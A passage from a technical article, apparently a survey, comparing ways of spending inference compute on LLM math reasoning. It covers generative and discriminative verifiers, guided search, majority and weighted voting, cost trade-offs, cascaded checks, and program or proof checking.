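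Khalifa and colleagues also tested beam search, a guided search that keeps several partial solutions at once. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat the discriminative verifier by about 5 points. Averaging four critiques added more than 5 points. They used only 100 of the MATH-500 problems, so each gain amounts to about five problems.

### The cost of 320 critiques

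Suppose an answer has ten steps. Guided search with eight candidates per step and K = 4 needs

8 × 10 × 4 = 320 critiques

to produce a single answer. Best-of-8 needs the same number if the verifier scores every step of all eight answers, but those critiques can all run at once. In guided search, each step has to wait for the verdict on the one before. She and colleagues normally used K = 10, which raises the total to 800.

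If each critique and each complete answer takes 500 tokens, the critiques use 160,000 tokens and the candidate steps use 4,000. That total would be enough to generate 328 complete answers. She et al. compared R-PRM only with a vote among eight answers, so their results don't show whether it would beat a vote that used as many tokens.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, made this kind of comparison. If S is the number of answers, V the number of critiques per answer, and λ the length of a critique divided by the length of an answer, the cost is

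C = S(1 + λV),

measured in answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to critique whole answers to MATH problems, with λ = 2. With 32 critiques per answer, the verifier matched the vote using a quarter as many answers. But each of those answers cost 65 times as much as an unchecked one. At equal compute, the vote did better until the budget was large. The table shows how much more compute the verifier needed than the vote.

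| Model and test | Compute to match the vote | Compute for a further gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier, MATH | 8 times | 128 times, for 3.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted only, MATH | 4 times | 64 times, for 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted only, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times, for 2.5% |

The vote stopped improving at around 128 answers, so a developer with a very large amount of compute has good reason to use some of it on critiques. The gains were largest on hard problems. On AIME 2024, the trained Llama verifier almost doubled the vote's success rate, though it used 256 times the compute. Verifier quality also matters. Training the verifier reduced the compute needed for a given accuracy by up to 16 times compared with prompting the same model.

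Singhi, Bansal and colleagues also estimated how best to divide a growing compute budget, C, between generating answers and critiquing them. The best number of answers grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of critiques per answer to C^0.39. With 16 times the compute, the best split would have about five times as many answers and about three times as many critiques of each. These exponents come from verifiers that judge whole answers, so they may not apply to R-PRM, which critiques every step.

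Step verifiers can save compute by checking less often than every step. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that less frequent checking tended to work better on AIME with medium or large budgets. Checking every second step would halve the 320 critiques.

Other studies also give reason to doubt that guided search is worth the extra compute. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that it did no better than best-of-N despite generating many more tokens, partly because the verifier became less reliable later in a solution. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), guided search with a small policy model scored 66.4% on MATH-500, barely above the 65.8% for best-of-64. Adding a penalty to the search raised its score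 to 70.2% with the same verifier, so the result also depends on the search method.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, offer a theoretical explanation. A score that guides a search should predict how well a partial solution will turn out. They prove that such guidance can keep computation from growing exponentially with the number of steps, T, if the score's error at each step is at most proportional to 1/T. To meet this condition, a verifier's error per step must be about half as large for a 20-step solution as for a ten-step one.

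### Adding a cheap score to the vote

A discriminative verifier can use far less compute than a generative one. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier to score complete answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Scoring 32 answers took 2% of the compute needed to write them. Having a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier critique each answer once took over 150%.

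| Method, 32 answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer did worse than the vote on all three mathematics tests. With more answers, it is more likely that at least one wrong answer gets a very high score. If each wrong answer has a 2% chance of this, the chance that at least one does is 15% with eight wrong answers and 48% with 32.

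The weighted vote reduces this risk. In the cosine problem from the opening section, suppose five of eight solutions give the wrong answer, 28, with scores of 0.95, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The other three give the right answer, 152, with scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.70. The majority vote picks 28, and so does best-of-8, because the highest single score is 0.95. The weighted vote picks 152, because its scores add up to 2.2 and those for 28 add up to 1.6.

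Montgomery and colleagues confirm that generative verification is worthwhile only with a large compute budget. On AIME 2025, combining the vote with a score that takes little compute did better than generative verification up to about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem, slightly more than it takes to write 32 answers. Above that, a generative verifier that wrote two critiques of each answer did better. The paper's narrow error margins understate the uncertainty in the weighted vote's lead over the majority vote, because they cover only the random choice of answers. On AIME, a lead of 2.2 points amounts to less than one problem.

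### When a verdict should overturn the vote

No method of choosing can help if all the answers are wrong. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took majority votes over 16 answers from three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time.

A verifier also has to avoid replacing right answers. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, give a test for this. Let Λ be the probability that a right answer gets a certain verdict, divided by the probability that a wrong answer gets it. An answer with fewer votes should replace the majority answer only if

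Λ > (odds that the majority answer is right) / (odds that the other answer is right).

Suppose answers with three votes out of four are right 75% of the time (odds of 3) and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). Λ must then exceed 3/0.25 = 12, so a verifier that passes 90% of right answers must pass fewer than 7.5% of wrong ones. If the vote is split two to two, any Λ above 1 is enough.

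R-PRM's results on ProcessBench suggest how hard it is to justify overturning a majority vote. After its first round of DPO, a "Yes" to the minority answer and a "No" to the majority answer would give a combined Λ of about 12.5 on MATH problems but only about 2.4 on Omni-MATH, if the two verdicts are independent. R-PRM could therefore barely justify overturning a three-to-one vote on MATH, and could not justify it on Omni-MATH's olympiad problems.

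Agrawal and colleagues had small models answer each question four times and called a checker only when the answers differed. Using a stronger model as the checker raised accuracy by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points on three tests, compared with a vote among the four answers. When the small models checked their own answers with the same prompt, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points. The stronger checker needed extra compute equal to between 44% and 100% of that used to generate the four answers.

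A stronger model may be more useful for answering the questions than for checking a weaker model's answers. When Ma and Zhang let a stronger model overrule a weaker one's vote, the combination never clearly beat a vote of just eight answers from the stronger model.

### Keeping an expensive check in reserve

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) combines a check that uses few resources with one that uses more. The first check scores each answer. The method rejects answers that score below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the second check.

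The thresholds depend on the loss assigned to each outcome. Suppose W is the true probability that an answer is right, and the losses are 1 for running the expensive check, 10 for accepting a wrong answer and 5 for rejecting a right one. The expected loss is then 10(1 − W) for accepting and 5W for rejecting. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when W is above 0.9, rejecting when W is below 0.2, and running the expensive check in between. A developer using R-PRM would first have to calibrate its scores so that they estimate W.

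The method reduces use of the stronger, more resource-intensive check most when the weaker check's scores are accurate and usually close to 0 or 1. On small Sudoku puzzles, using the stronger check on every move solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 checks per puzzle. The combined method solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and the weaker check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest MATH problems, where the weaker check's scores were less decisive, the combined method reached 60% with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

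Kiyani and colleagues also send a small random share of the confident cases to the stronger check, which lets the method adjust its thresholds and control both kinds of error. This guarantee assumes that the stronger check is correct, so if that check is a generative verifier, the guarantee doesn't cover the verifier's mistakes.

### A rule for choosing

A developer needs a few hundred labelled questions to compare the options. The most useful figures are the accuracy of the vote and the share of questions with at least one right answer among the sampled answers. If the two are close, a better verifier can add very little, and the compute should go towards a stronger policy model.

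1. Use no verifier when the sampled answers agree, or when no available verifier beats the vote on the labelled questions. As long as the vote is still improving, more answers are usually the best use of extra compute.
2. Use a cheap direct scorer with a weighted vote when answers often disagree and the scorer's training data resembles the new questions. The cost is so low that even a small gain is worth having.
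3. Use a generative verifier when the vote has stopped improving, the problems are hard and the verifier is good enough to overturn a majority. It also makes sense for proofs and other long answers, where there may be no common final answer to count.
4. Use a cheap check with an expensive one in reserve when mistakes are costly and the cheap score settles many cases reliably.

Guided search should come last, after a test against best-of-N and a vote with the same total compute.

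### When a program can check the answer

If a program can test each answer, one that passes is enough, even if all the others are wrong, so it no longer matters which answer is most common. If a policy model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one of 64 attempts will be right 96% of the time, though a majority vote could easily miss it. The best use of compute is then to generate more answers and test each one. If the test is slow, a scorer that needs little compute can rank the answers so that the most promising are tested first.

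Software tests can pass a wrong program. Suppose they pass every correct program and 1% of wrong ones. If 5% of attempts are correct, 84% of the programs that pass are correct. If only 0.1% of attempts are correct, that share falls to 9%. On very hard problems, a developer therefore needs stricter tests or a generative verifier to review the programs that pass.

Running code is weaker evidence when the policy model writes a program to calculate an answer, because the program may run without errors but solve the wrong problem. Such programs can still be useful. Ma and Zhang replaced the voted answer only when at least six of eight programs agreed on a different one, which corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Additional reasoning by the same model changed very few answers.

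A proof checker such as Lean gives much stronger evidence because it checks every step of a formal proof. The formal statement may still differ in meaning from the original question. A generative verifier or a person should focus on comparing the two, since critiques of individual proof steps would add almost nothing.
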